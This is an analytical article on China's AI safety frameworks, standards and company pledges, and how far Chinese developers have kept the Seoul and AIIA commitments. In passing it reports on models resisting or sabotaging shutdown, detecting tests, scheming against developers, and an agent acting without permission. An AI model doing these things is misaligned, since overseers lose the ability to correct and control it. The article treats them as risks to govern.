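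The people who spoke for the drafting bodies after framework 3.0 had more mundane concerns. When CCTV News asked Wang Zhiwei what was missing from current compliance work, Wang first named regular professional testing for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. Wang then named coordination where AI overlaps with data security and personal information protection.

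Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a testing system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. In the parts that CCTV broadcast, neither official mentioned models that resist shutdown, although the framework they were explaining has a box about them. Guardrail tests would be useful against such models too. But the officials were describing what they expect companies to do next, which is probably a better guide to the CAC's working priorities than an essay on human survival.

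### Foreign or domestic readers?

If TC260 wrote the frameworks mainly for foreigners, the passages on loss of control could be diplomacy. Sheehan and Singer wrote in October 2025 that a text for foreign readers should be read first as part of China's AI diplomacy, while a text for domestic readers is much more likely to reflect what Chinese experts think and what regulators will do.

There are two main pieces of evidence that the frameworks were written for a foreign audience. Framework 1.0 and Framework 2.0 both came with an official English translation. TC260 also wrote that it created Framework 1.0 to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, the Chinese government's statement of how the world should govern AI, and to promote consensus among governments.

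A CNCERT/CC official also said, in the CAC's notice on framework 2.0 (translated by Geopolitechs), that the release would help advance cooperation under multilateral mechanisms. Lin's article in a state newspaper presented the same edition as a guideline for global collaboration, but the article was in English and so would be expected to stress what matters to foreigners.

Sheehan and Singer, however, conclude that framework 2.0 is primarily domestic. They see it as a roadmap for the Chinese bureaucracy that also lets China lead by example abroad, but not as preparation for any specific international agreement. The CAC launched it at China Cybersecurity Week, which they call a thoroughly domestic event. At the United Nations General Assembly the following week, China presented a different document, a rather vague initiative on international cooperation in applying AI. They also note that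 framework 1.0 had already led to domestic technical standards.

The translation and the launch venue are weaker evidence of the intended readers than they look. A translation takes little effort, and Chinese companies abroad and foreign companies in China need one anyway. Cybersecurity Week is the CAC's own annual event, so the CAC would probably launch a new document there whoever it was written for. It launched all three editions at the event, in Guangzhou, Kunming and Jinan.

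China's choice not to release the frameworks at an international event is more informative, and it made that choice again with framework 3.0. In July 2026 it hosted the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where the government published an action plan for cooperation on AI. The signing ceremony for the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization took place the same week, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly industry digest from a state engineering centre. TC260 released framework 3.0 two months later, in Jinan. The new preface no longer mentions the Global AI Governance Initiative, although Xinhua's notice still does. The framework still has an English translation.

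So Sheehan and Singer are probably right that the document as a whole is for a domestic audience, but the passages on loss of control may well be meant for foreigners. Zhang and colleagues note that framework 2.0 calls for more consensus on tackling loss of control collaboratively. In framework 3.0, the principle on loss of control calls for international consensus and the trustworthy use of AI worldwide, whereas the principle on combining technology and management is about dividing responsibility between developers, service providers and users.

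Framework 3.0 also contains evidence against the suspicion that it was written for diplomatic purposes, to make China look responsible. Its nine pages on managing the permissions and memories of AI agents and its entry on models that sabotage their shutdown scripts would be of little use for that, and make more sense as advice to engineers.

The strongest domestic evidence that TC260 meant its framework for use in China is that standards followed, but this evidence covers only the passages those standards implement. If regulators turned the paragraphs on fake videos into rules but not the paragraph on runaway AI, the rules show that TC260 meant the paragraphs on fake videos for domestic use and reveal very little about its intent for the rest.

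### From framework to rule

Sheehan and Singer compare framework 2.0 to the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is also non-binding, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and other regulatory tools much faster. TC260 took a first step in January 2025, only four months after framework 1.0, when it published a draft "AI Safety Standards System". The draft was a plan that set out the existing and future technical standards needed to carry out the framework, and it didn't oblige companies to do anything. Framework 1.0 itself had only one sentence on loss of control.

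Some of the planned standards, on labelling AI-generated content, took effect in September 2025. They are the clearest case of a binding rule on a subject the framework covers. Labels help viewers recognise synthetic videos, which is useful against fraud and fake news but doesn't address the risk of a model escaping its developer's servers. The framework also may not have caused these standards, since China's 2023 measures on generative AI already required labels on generated images and videos a year before framework 1.0.

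A second standard, GB/T 45654-2025, allows a more direct test. The authorities issued this recommended standard on basic security requirements for generative AI services in April 2025. It grew out of the February 2024 guidance, which covered long-term risks that TC260 left out of the draft standard. The drafters had a chance to restore the subject, since Framework 1.0, which lists loss of control, appeared seven months before the final version. According to Zhang and colleagues, the final standard addresses 31 categories of risk across content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and the reliability of services, but loss of control is not one of these areas.

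TC260's guide to emergency response for generative AI services comes closer. The committee published a draft in December 2024 and the final guide in September 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, it sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and sets out what to do before, during and after an emergency. It also recommends automated real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, which would help a company notice a model behaving strangely. But TC260 took the ten categories from a 2023 standard, and the incidents that Zhang and colleagues mention are AI-generated cyberattacks, tampering with models and backdoors. In the last two, a person attacks the model, so the guide is mostly about cybersecurity, and detecting strange model behavior is a possible side benefit.

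Ten days after framework 2.0, TC260 invited organizations to help draft a formal standard for grading risks. SESEC gives its title as "Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application". The draft recommended standard that China Briefing analysed appears to be the result. Of the follow-ups, this standard has the most potential to address frontier risk, because the framework's grading scheme considers a system's level of intelligence. A regulator could require tests for dangerous capabilities when a system receives a high grade. However, the title refers only to applications, so the standard may not cover unreleased models.

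Instead of passing a general AI law, the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, adding language on monitoring and assessing AI risks and on security oversight. That language doesn't single out loss of control, but officials could later use it as a basis for rules on the subject. Geopolitechs argued in September 2025 that the CAC had not rushed to issue new binding rules after those on generative AI, and was instead maintaining its influence through annual updates to the framework. On that view, the framework is partly a substitute for binding rules.

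The CAC can still issue binding rules. Its interim measures on AI services that imitate human interaction took effect in mid-July 2026, according to the industry digest. Ten months earlier, Framework 2.0 had put emotional dependence on such services in the same category as loss of control, which still had no binding regulation of its own. A pact on agents came out the same week as the measures, but it was self-regulatory and dealt with protecting personal information.

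| Follow-up | Force | Content, data or cybersecurity? | Loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft standards system (January 2025) | Plan for standards | Covers the whole of framework 1.0 | At most a small part |
| Basic security requirements for generative AI (April 2025) | Recommended standard | Yes, mainly content and users' rights | No |
| Labelling of AI-generated content (September 2025) | Mandatory standard | Yes, content | No |
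| Emergency response guide (September 2025) | Guidance | Yes, mainly cybersecurity | Indirectly, through monitoring and emergency plans |
| Standard for grading AI applications (call in September 2025) | Draft recommended standard | Covers applications of all kinds | Indirectly, through the level of intelligence |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law (October 2025) | Law | Yes, plus general language on AI risks | Not specifically |
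| Measures on human-like AI services (July 2026) | Regulation | Yes, content and effects on users | No |

The follow-up rules that bind companies deal with content, cybersecurity or the treatment of users, and any help they might give against loss of control is a by-product. Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude that the rules they reviewed primarily target content-level and security-related harms rather than catastrophic risk. They recommend that Chinese regulators require evaluations of catastrophic risk and make frontier developers maintain safety policies with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which suggests that regulators do not already require these measures.

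Indifference is not the only possible explanation. Fake videos and user loneliness are already problems, and a regulator can easily check whether a video has a label. Checking whether a model would resist shutdown is much harder, especially if the model can detect that it is being tested. Sheehan and Singer describe the science of measuring AI safety as immature everywhere, and Wang Zhiwei's remarks suggest that China lacks regular testing even for ordinary guardrails.

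Other governments have written rules on loss of control without waiting for a reliable test. Zhang and colleagues point to California's SB 53, which since January 2026 has required large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including models that evade their developer's control. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers loss of control. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with binding law. Both governments had developers explain how they would deal with the problem, and the CAC could do the same. The difference more likely reflects China's regulatory priorities. Sheehan and Singer identify control over politically sensitive content as the core driver of its binding AI rules so far.

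It is too early to judge framework 3.0 in this way. TC260 produced a draft standards plan four months after the first edition, and at that pace a plan for the third would arrive around January 2027. A standard based on framework 3.0 could require developers to test whether a model accepts a shutdown command.

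## What did Chinese companies promise in Seoul and at home?

No binding Chinese rule yet deals specifically with loss of control, so this section looks at the companies' own pledges. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024 promised not to build or release a model if they can't make it safe enough. Only three Chinese companies have signed. The AIIA commitments of December 2024 have many more Chinese signatories but don't include that promise.

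### What the Seoul signatories agreed to

The UK and South Korean governments organized the Seoul text around three outcomes: signatories manage the risks of their frontier models, hold themselves accountable for doing so, and are "appropriately transparent" to outsiders. Eight numbered paragraphs give the details, and the most demanding ones concern thresholds.

A threshold is the point at which a severe risk from a model becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it. For example, a company might set one at the point where a model could give someone without scientific training real help in making a dangerous virus. The company assesses its models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training, and monitors how close they are to the threshold. If a model reaches it, the company adds safeguards, such as changing how the model behaves, and continues developing and deploying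 the model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, the signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Signatories also agreed to explain how they chose their thresholds and to give specific examples of intolerable situations. Their safety frameworks were due by the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025.

The promise is weak in several ways. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. It can change its approach if it publicly explains why, and it can withhold commercially sensitive details. The commitments also apply only to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A Chinese company whose best model is some months behind the American leaders could argue that it has no frontier model and therefore no obligations yet.

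The Seoul text refers to "severe risks" without naming specific dangers such as biological weapons or loss of control, and leaves the examples to the companies. A signature therefore shows that a company accepts the idea of a limit, but readers would have to read the company's framework to learn which dangers it has in mind.

Under the text, signatories should also give trusted actors information that is too sensitive to publish. Where appropriate, these actors include each company's home government, which for a Chinese company is the Chinese government.

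### The three Chinese signatories

The UK and Republic of Korea governments published the official page on 21 May 2024, and the British government added four organizations to the original 16 on 7 February 2025. The additions were MiniMax, 01.AI and, according to MLex, Nvidia and Magic AI. As of June 2026, the page showed no later update. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026), a blue book on AI safety governance, also counts 20 signatories as of September 2025.

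All three Chinese signatories are start-ups. Singer ranks Zhipu (now Z.ai) third in China by market share among companies that provide language models to businesses. According to MLex, MiniMax makes multimodal models and character-based chatbots, while 01.AI, founded by the former Google executive Kai-Fu Lee, specializes in open-source models. Tencent has backed both Zhipu and MiniMax but has not signed the commitments, and neither have Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei or DeepSeek.

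MiniMax and 01.AI signed on a Friday, and the Paris summit began the following Monday. The Seoul text sets no separate deadline for companies that signed late, so the two had only a weekend to publish their safety frameworks. They probably didn't plan to meet that deadline unless their frameworks were already nearly ready.

The UK government made Chinese participation sound broader than it was. In a May 2024 press release, it announced that "leading AI tech companies including from China and the UAE" had promised not to develop or deploy models with risks they couldn't sufficiently mitigate. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them at the time.

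The organizers had approached Chinese companies, and Singer argues that the absence of the others did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest. But Singer doesn't name any company that declined or say what reasons it gave.

Singer does describe a pattern that could explain some of it. Chinese institutions often launch a domestic version of an international idea before joining the international one, because an idea with Chinese roots has more legitimacy at home. In 2023, for example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit, in Britain. If companies work the same way, we would expect them to sign the Seoul commitments once they had a Chinese pledge.

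This fits MiniMax and 01.AI, which signed the AIIA commitments in December 2024 and the Seoul commitments about six weeks later. It doesn't fit the other 14 original AIIA signatories that had not signed in Seoul, none of which had signed the Seoul commitments by June 2026. Large companies may have been reluctant to sign a document from foreign governments without a sign of approval from their own, but that is a guess.

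### The AIIA commitments

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) dates the AIIA commitments to 24 December 2024 and calls them the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had taken. CAICT's blue book says that CAICT researched and drafted the text through the alliance.

The 17 original signatories include four language-model start-ups (DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) and six large technology companies or their subsidiaries (Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Ant Group and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine). The others are iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, 360 Security, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI company. Some are hard to recognize in AGORA's English copy, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), because it translates their registered names. It lists DeepSeek as "Beijing DeepQuest" and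 MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu Technology".

The companies made six commitments:

1. **Risk management:** appoint a leader responsible for AI safety and a specialized team, set "realistic safety risk baselines", take appropriate measures when releasing open-source models, and manage risks throughout development and deployment.
2. **Testing:** have experts attack each model before its release or update to find weaknesses (red-teaming), and evaluate large models' reasoning and decision-making, including in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.
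3. **Data:** detect and deal with poisoned training data, encrypt operational data, and stop models from revealing business secrets or private information.
4. **Infrastructure:** monitor the software and hardware that AI systems run on, test them for security holes, and prepare for incidents.
5. **Transparency:** disclose safety measures and tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it may carry.
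6. **Research:** study the risks of frontier applications such as agents and robots, and share the findings.

Most of this would be sensible for any company that sells AI, whether or not its models could cause a catastrophe. That includes testing models in the listed fields. A hospital needs to know whether a model gives reliable medical advice, but such a test won't show whether the model could help someone design a pathogen.

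Loss of control comes up once, in the sixth commitment, where signatories promise to assess risks including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in frontier applications. This is a promise to do research, so a company could keep it by publishing a paper on why its agents are hard to control and still sell those agents.

### Where the two texts differ

Singer finds that the pledges strongly resemble each other, with some identical language, and concludes that the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese one directly. The pledges are most alike in the parts that constrain companies least.

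| Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments, December 2024 | How close? |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks across the life cycle, including before deployment (I) | Manage risks across the life cycle; red-team before release or update (1, 2) | Close |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain them and give examples (II) | Set "realistic safety risk baselines" (1) | Weak |
| Explain how safeguards will keep risks within thresholds, including security for unreleased models (III) | Outline how to identify and reduce risks; secure data and infrastructure (1, 3, 4) | Partial, with no limit to stay within |
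| Set out what happens when a model reaches a threshold; in the extreme, don't develop or deploy it (IV) | Nothing | No counterpart |
| Keep investing in better risk management (V) | Continuously improve; research frontier risks (preamble, 6) | Partial |
| Assign roles, responsibilities and resources (VI) | Appoint a leader and a specialized team (1) | Close |
| Report publicly on implementation; share more with trusted actors, including governments (VII) | Disclose safety measures, capabilities, limitations and risks (5) | Close on public disclosure only |
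| Explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks and compliance (VIII) | Accept the oversight of all stakeholders (preamble) | Weak |
| Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit | Nothing | No counterpart |
| No catastrophic risks named, but companies must give examples | No catastrophic risks named; "uncontrollable elements" as a research subject (6) | Weak |
| Nothing on open-source releases | Appropriate safety measures for open-source projects (1) | Only in the AIIA text |
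| Nothing on poisoned training data | Detect and address data poisoning (3) | Only in the AIIA text |

The AIIA text is better in a few places. Its line on open-source safety covers something Chinese companies do, since they release many powerful open models, although the "appropriate" measures it promises could mean almost anything. The promise to appoint a responsible leader is also more concrete than the Seoul promise to assign roles.

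But the AIIA text lacks the core of the Seoul text, a threshold of danger beyond which the company has to stop. The nearest thing is the "risk baseline", which the AIIA text doesn't define. In computer security, a baseline is usually a minimum standard, such as a set of protections that every system must have, and a model can meet that standard and still be too dangerous to release.

A company whose model can help a novice make a virus could red-team the model, discover the problem, add the safeguards it considered appropriate, mention the remaining risk in the documentation and release the model, all without breaking any of the six AIIA commitments. If it had also signed the Seoul commitments and set its threshold at helping a novice make a virus, releasing the model with the risk still above that threshold would break its Seoul commitment.

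CAICT knew about thresholds but left them out. According to Concordia AI, CAICT asked the signatories to send details of their safety work by 15 March 2025, and referred to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which both tie safeguards to how dangerous a model's capabilities are. In its blue book, CAICT also advises companies to decide how much frontier risk they will accept, again with OpenAI as the example.

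In the blue book, CAICT summarizes the Seoul commitments as a promise to complete specified tests before releasing models. It omits the thresholds and the promise not to deploy, leaving roughly the part that is also in the Chinese text.

Singer suggests an economic reason for the missing red lines. The Chinese government wants AI to boost growth and, after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic, wants to show that it won't overregulate. A rule that could stop a company from releasing its best model would undermine that effort. This is plausible and fits the "first priority" that TC260 gives to innovation in its frameworks.

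It's harder to say whether the companies themselves objected to thresholds, because the two pledges differ in who organized them as well as in what they contain. Alibaba may have signed only the Chinese pledge because it was Chinese, because it was easier to keep, or both. A Chinese pledge with thresholds would help separate these explanations, and CAICT had an opportunity to write one in July 2025.

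### The July 2025 version

That month CAICT published a revised text, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, in CnAISDA's name. Concordia AI's newsletter lists the network's founding members as Tsinghua and Peking universities, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, three state-backed laboratories and two government-affiliated think tanks, one of which is CAICT. No company that signed the December commitments is a founding member.

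CnAISDA hosted a session on AI development and safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, released the text there with representatives of Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the other think tank, according to the CAICT notice that Secrss republished. CAICT did the work under CnAISDA's name. As AI Frontiers pointed out that October, CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget, so it was poorly placed to check on companies.

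Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter on the conference, reports that the first five commitments stayed the same. CAICT rewrote the sixth and added a seventh, on international cooperation. Under the seventh, companies would join global dialogues on AI safety and share their experience of identifying, assessing and reducing risks. They would also teach the public about AI and train people to use it, which has little to do with frontier risk.

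The sixth commitment now includes preventing risks "in frontier fields". Companies would study how people might misuse AI in these fields and prevent misuse in high-risk scenarios. The AI Frontiers article and Concordia AI both report slightly more emphasis on frontier risk here, although Concordia AI notes that the text never defines the risks. Yu may have had weapons in mind, having warned in the same session that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

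The new version, however, is weaker than the old one on loss of control. CAICT removed the references to "uncontrollable elements", agents and robots. The only specific danger left in the sixth commitment is misuse (*lanyong*, 滥用), in which a person does harm with an AI system that works as intended. *Shikong*, the Chinese word for loss of control, doesn't appear in the text. The drafters may only have wanted a tidier sentence, and the broad phrase about frontier risks could still cover loss of control. But anyone who cites the July version as a sign of growing concern should specify that the added detail is about misuse.

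The new version doesn't contain thresholds or a promise not to deploy either. The lack of thresholds is more striking this time because the institutions around CnAISDA have included them in documents for policymakers and researchers. CnAISDA's founding document, quoted in the AI Frontiers article, calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped to release the pledge, presented its risk framework at the same conference, with red lines that, according to Concordia AI, cover self-replication and strategic deception. The absence of thresholds from the pledge for companies makes Singer's explanation, that red lines looked too restrictive for industry, more convincing.

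A small difference between the two official language versions also hints at the intended readers. The Chinese version describes self-discipline as a key to winning "society's trust" (*shehui xinren*, 社会信任), while the English version refers to the trust "of the international community".

### Did DeepSeek skip a second round?

Karson Elmgren, Scott Singer and Oliver Guest wrote in AI Frontiers that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from the July document, which they called a "second round of commitments". If true, this would be worrying, because DeepSeek had become China's most famous AI developer only six months earlier and would seem to have backed away just as the text began to mention frontier risks.

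In a reply under the article, a reader calls it highly misleading. The reader says that no company had signed the July document yet because it was the AIIA's plan for future work, and that DeepSeek and others had just reported on how they were carrying out the original commitments.

In the Chinese original, the December 2024 text ends with a list of companies. The July text has no such list, and its opening paragraph attributes the launch to the "members" of CnAISDA. DeepSeek's absence therefore doesn't distinguish it from Alibaba, Huawei or any other company. CAICT's blue book, from six months later, attaches the companies' signatures to the December commitments and mentions the July document separately, without any signatories. If companies did sign the July version, CAICT didn't say so in either document.

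The July document has seven commitments in the same form as the original six, and the drafters call them "our code of conduct". It isn't a work plan, because it doesn't assign tasks or set dates. The plan for future work is in the accompanying notice, where CAICT promises to put the new text into practice with "the signatory companies" through disclosure and testing.

That phrase is somewhat ambiguous because the notice doesn't specify what those companies had signed. CAICT may have assumed that the update also covered anyone who signed in December. Concordia AI seems to read it this way, since it lists new signatories among the changes in the updated version. On that reading, the update would cover DeepSeek too. There is no evidence on either reading that DeepSeek refused anything.

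The correction clears DeepSeek, but it also makes the July text weaker evidence about the companies, because no company is known to have signed the new wording on frontier misuse or international cooperation. Unlike the December commitments, which industry agreed to, the new wording shows only what CAICT and its partners wanted from industry.

### Who has joined since

By the time of the Shanghai conference, five more companies had signed the AIIA commitments: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecommunications company ZTE, and the cybersecurity firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. CAICT still gave the total as 22 in January 2026. A month later, China Daily reported that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* referred to voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies. There were 17 original signatories, so the lower figure isn't a sign that anyone withdrew. CAICT's blue book doesn't mention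 any revision of the text after July 2025.

None of the newcomers was a leading developer of frontier models. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, was not among the 22 companies in January 2026 and had not joined the Seoul commitments by June.

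## Have the companies done what they promised?

The Seoul commitment to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 is the easiest to check. Eight months after that summit, the article in AI Frontiers concluded that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. The AIIA commitments are harder to judge because they mostly concern companies' internal work.

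### The three Seoul signatories

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tracks which developers have published policies on severe risks. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), updated that December, lists twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. All are Seoul signatories, and none is Chinese. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), MiniMax and 01.AI were by then ten months late with theirs.

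MiniMax and 01.AI still had no framework in December. Their signing only days before the deadline doesn't explain this, because Nvidia and Magic joined at the same time and both are on METR's list of companies with frameworks. A lack of staff doesn't explain it well either, since Magic is a small start-up.

The evidence on Z.ai is more recent and comes from the company itself. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, publishes ratings twice a year in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). In the institute's survey, Z.ai chose the option "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". The word "yet" was part of the multiple-choice option, so it doesn't indicate that Z.ai had a framework on the way. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline.

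The institute doesn't rate MiniMax or 01.AI, so the latest judgement on those two dates from December 2025. The latest on Z.ai dates from June 2026. A framework that any of these companies published in the autumn of 2026 would not appear in either source.

It is getting harder for Z.ai to use the excuse that its models aren't at the frontier. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when it was released on 16 June 2026. The leading closed models were still ahead, but Naver, G42 and Cohere published frameworks even though they weren't leading the field either.

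### What Z.ai reports about its own work

Z.ai's survey answers describe more safety work than its public documents do. The company reported a written policy of promptly telling a regulator when testing shows that a model exceeds its "unacceptable-risk" threshold. The survey defines this threshold as a level of risk that bars deployment under the company's own safety framework. Z.ai had given the Future of Life Institute the same answer in late 2025. Either it has an internal framework that it hasn't published, or it answered yes without a threshold in mind. OpenAI, which has published its framework, answered that it had no written requirement to notify anyone.

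Z.ai also ticked all five emergency measures in the survey. It reported that it had successfully tested a worldwide rollback to an earlier model, that it could complete one within twelve hours, and that it had held at least one live emergency drill in the previous year. TC260 recommends this kind of preparation, which should work for models on Z.ai's own servers but can't work for downloaded copies of GLM-5.2.

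Other survey answers are less encouraging. Z.ai commissioned no independent organization to test its best public model for dangerous capabilities before release, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each named at least one outside tester. Asked for a plan to keep very advanced AI controllable, Z.ai said it had an internal one but hadn't published it because the field was developing rapidly and many uncertainties remained.

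The survey also asked companies to describe their safety teams and to distinguish everyday product safety from longer-term research. Z.ai listed a Safety Center with more than ten technical staff, whose work is all product safety: safety classifiers, online controls and preventing jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). In late 2025, Z.ai had reported 20 to 30 technical staff in three teams, though the two figures may not cover the same people.

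The public documents for GLM-5, the model that the institute assessed, contain one number that bears on frontier risk: a score of 43.2 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether AI can find security holes in real open-source software. Z.ai reported the score only as a measure of how good the model is. According to the institute, the score was not part of a risk assessment, though it could have been if Z.ai had set a threshold to compare it with.

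Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, went further than the company by signing the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The institute found no signatures from the leaders of any other company it rated. This is better evidence of worry than the company's signature in Seoul, because the head of an AI developer is questioning the direction of the whole industry. However, signing does not commit Z.ai to anything, and it requires little sacrifice while no government is preparing such a ban.

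### The AIIA signatories

The reader who corrected the AI Frontiers article cited disclosures that DeepSeek and others had made in July 2025. The reader links to a CAICT web page but names no company besides DeepSeek and describes no specific measure. The comment is evidence that companies reported something, but they could have left out frontier risk and reported only on data protection and network security, which the commitments also cover.

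A second way to check is to read the documents that companies publish with their models. The Future of Life Institute looked in them for tests in five areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous AI research, scheming against the developer, and manipulation. It found no mention of such tests for DeepSeek's V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. So whatever DeepSeek told CAICT in 2025, it wasn't telling users about frontier-risk tests a year later.

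The institute's reviewers credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to act against their developers' intentions. They also noted an incident in which Alibaba's AI acted as an agent without permission, and thought the company had dealt with it properly. This is close to what the AIIA text means by researching "uncontrollable elements", and is the best public example of a Chinese company doing so.

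A broader count suggests that leading Chinese developers usually release models without any safety disclosure. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarizes a Reuters story about a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The study covered 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The researchers found published safety results that they could match to a specific model for 31 of these releases, nine of which had results available by launch. They found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, or 95 percent.

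Seven of the nine developers have signed the AIIA commitments, directly or through a subsidiary. The other two, Moonshot and StepFun, weren't among the 22 signatories in January 2026. The signatories promised to disclose their safety measures and their models' risks, which is hard to reconcile with 813 releases without any disclosure. But the count starts almost four years before the pledge and gives minor models the same weight as flagships, so it is better evidence of a long-standing habit than of how often companies have broken this promise.

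The evidence that the signatories kept their promises is stronger for testing. CAICT works with the AIIA to bring companies into its safety evaluations. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports that in July 2025 CAICT released results for 15 models from three companies, including two models from DeepSeek. CAICT's tests have found high risks in Chinese models, but CAICT anonymizes most of the results it reports, so the public often can't tell which models did badly.

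Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it also spares them the embarrassment of a bad result. The pledge could have been a more credible signal of concern if signing it had exposed them to that risk.

### How the AI Safety Index scores Chinese developers

For the July 2026 edition of the index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Each expert graded the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The earlier scores below come from the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

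| Company | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Grade for safety frameworks, July 2026 | Framework published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D | Yes |
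| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.33 | F | No |

All three Chinese companies' scores fell, DeepSeek's by more than half. Part of the decline may be because the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use to the test. Z.ai and Alibaba still scored higher than the American company xAI and the French company Mistral.

Z.ai and Alibaba have no safety frameworks, and each got a D- in that category. The reviewers gave them some credit for having safety teams and signing commitments, although one reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

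The grades for separate areas are more informative about frontier risk than the total. In the current harms category, which covers areas such as privacy, watermarking and performance on safety benchmarks, Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C-, above Meta's D- and xAI's F. In risk assessment, which mostly covers testing for dangerous capabilities, all three Chinese companies got an F. This matches the pattern in China's binding rules. The institute likewise writes that the companies' ratings largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment rather than "independent safety leadership".

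The index may be somewhat hard on Chinese companies. One indicator is whether a company reports to a transparency scheme that the G7 set up, and the institute notes that Chinese developers aren't based in a G7 country. It also acknowledges that a fair comparison is difficult because voluntary promises are common in the United States, while Chinese companies more often follow draft rules and government standards. Reviewers of the December 2025 edition thought Chinese regulation gave the companies some baseline accountability.

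Chinese companies could also have helped themselves by answering the survey. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond, and neither did xAI or Mistral. The panel isn't purely Western, since one of its seven experts is Zeng Yi, whom CnAISDA features on its website as one of its leaders.

### The same test for Western signatories

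Twelve of the 20 Seoul signatories had published a policy by December 2025. On METR's list, the five non-Chinese companies without one are Mistral, IBM, Inflection AI, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. So 12 of the 17 non-Chinese companies kept the promise to publish, compared with none of the three Chinese companies. If the 12 had been chosen at random from the 20, the chance of including no Chinese company would be only about 5 percent. Being Chinese, or something that goes with it, probably affects whether a company publishes, but three companies are a very small sample.

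The Seoul text also specifies what the companies' published policies should contain. Nine of the twelve policies contain thresholds for dangerous capabilities, according to METR. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only six companies have all three elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. If all three are required, 14 of the 20 signatories had fallen short, and 11 of those 14 weren't Chinese.

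Even the best policies have since weakened. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text makes no exception for competitors' actions, although it lets a company change its approach if it publicly explains why. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

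Further down the table, xAI has thresholds but no procedure for deciding about deployment when one is crossed. Like Z.ai, Mistral signed in Seoul but has published nothing. According to the institute, Mistral has also been the most dismissive of frontier risk of all the companies it rated.

The failures still differ in whether outsiders can detect them. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote down specific promises, so when they softened them, outsiders could compare the old and new versions and object. Outsiders haven't seen Z.ai's thresholds, so they couldn't tell if it weakened them. A company that publishes a strong policy and later weakens it opens itself to a criticism that a company with no policy does not face, even if both release the same risky model.

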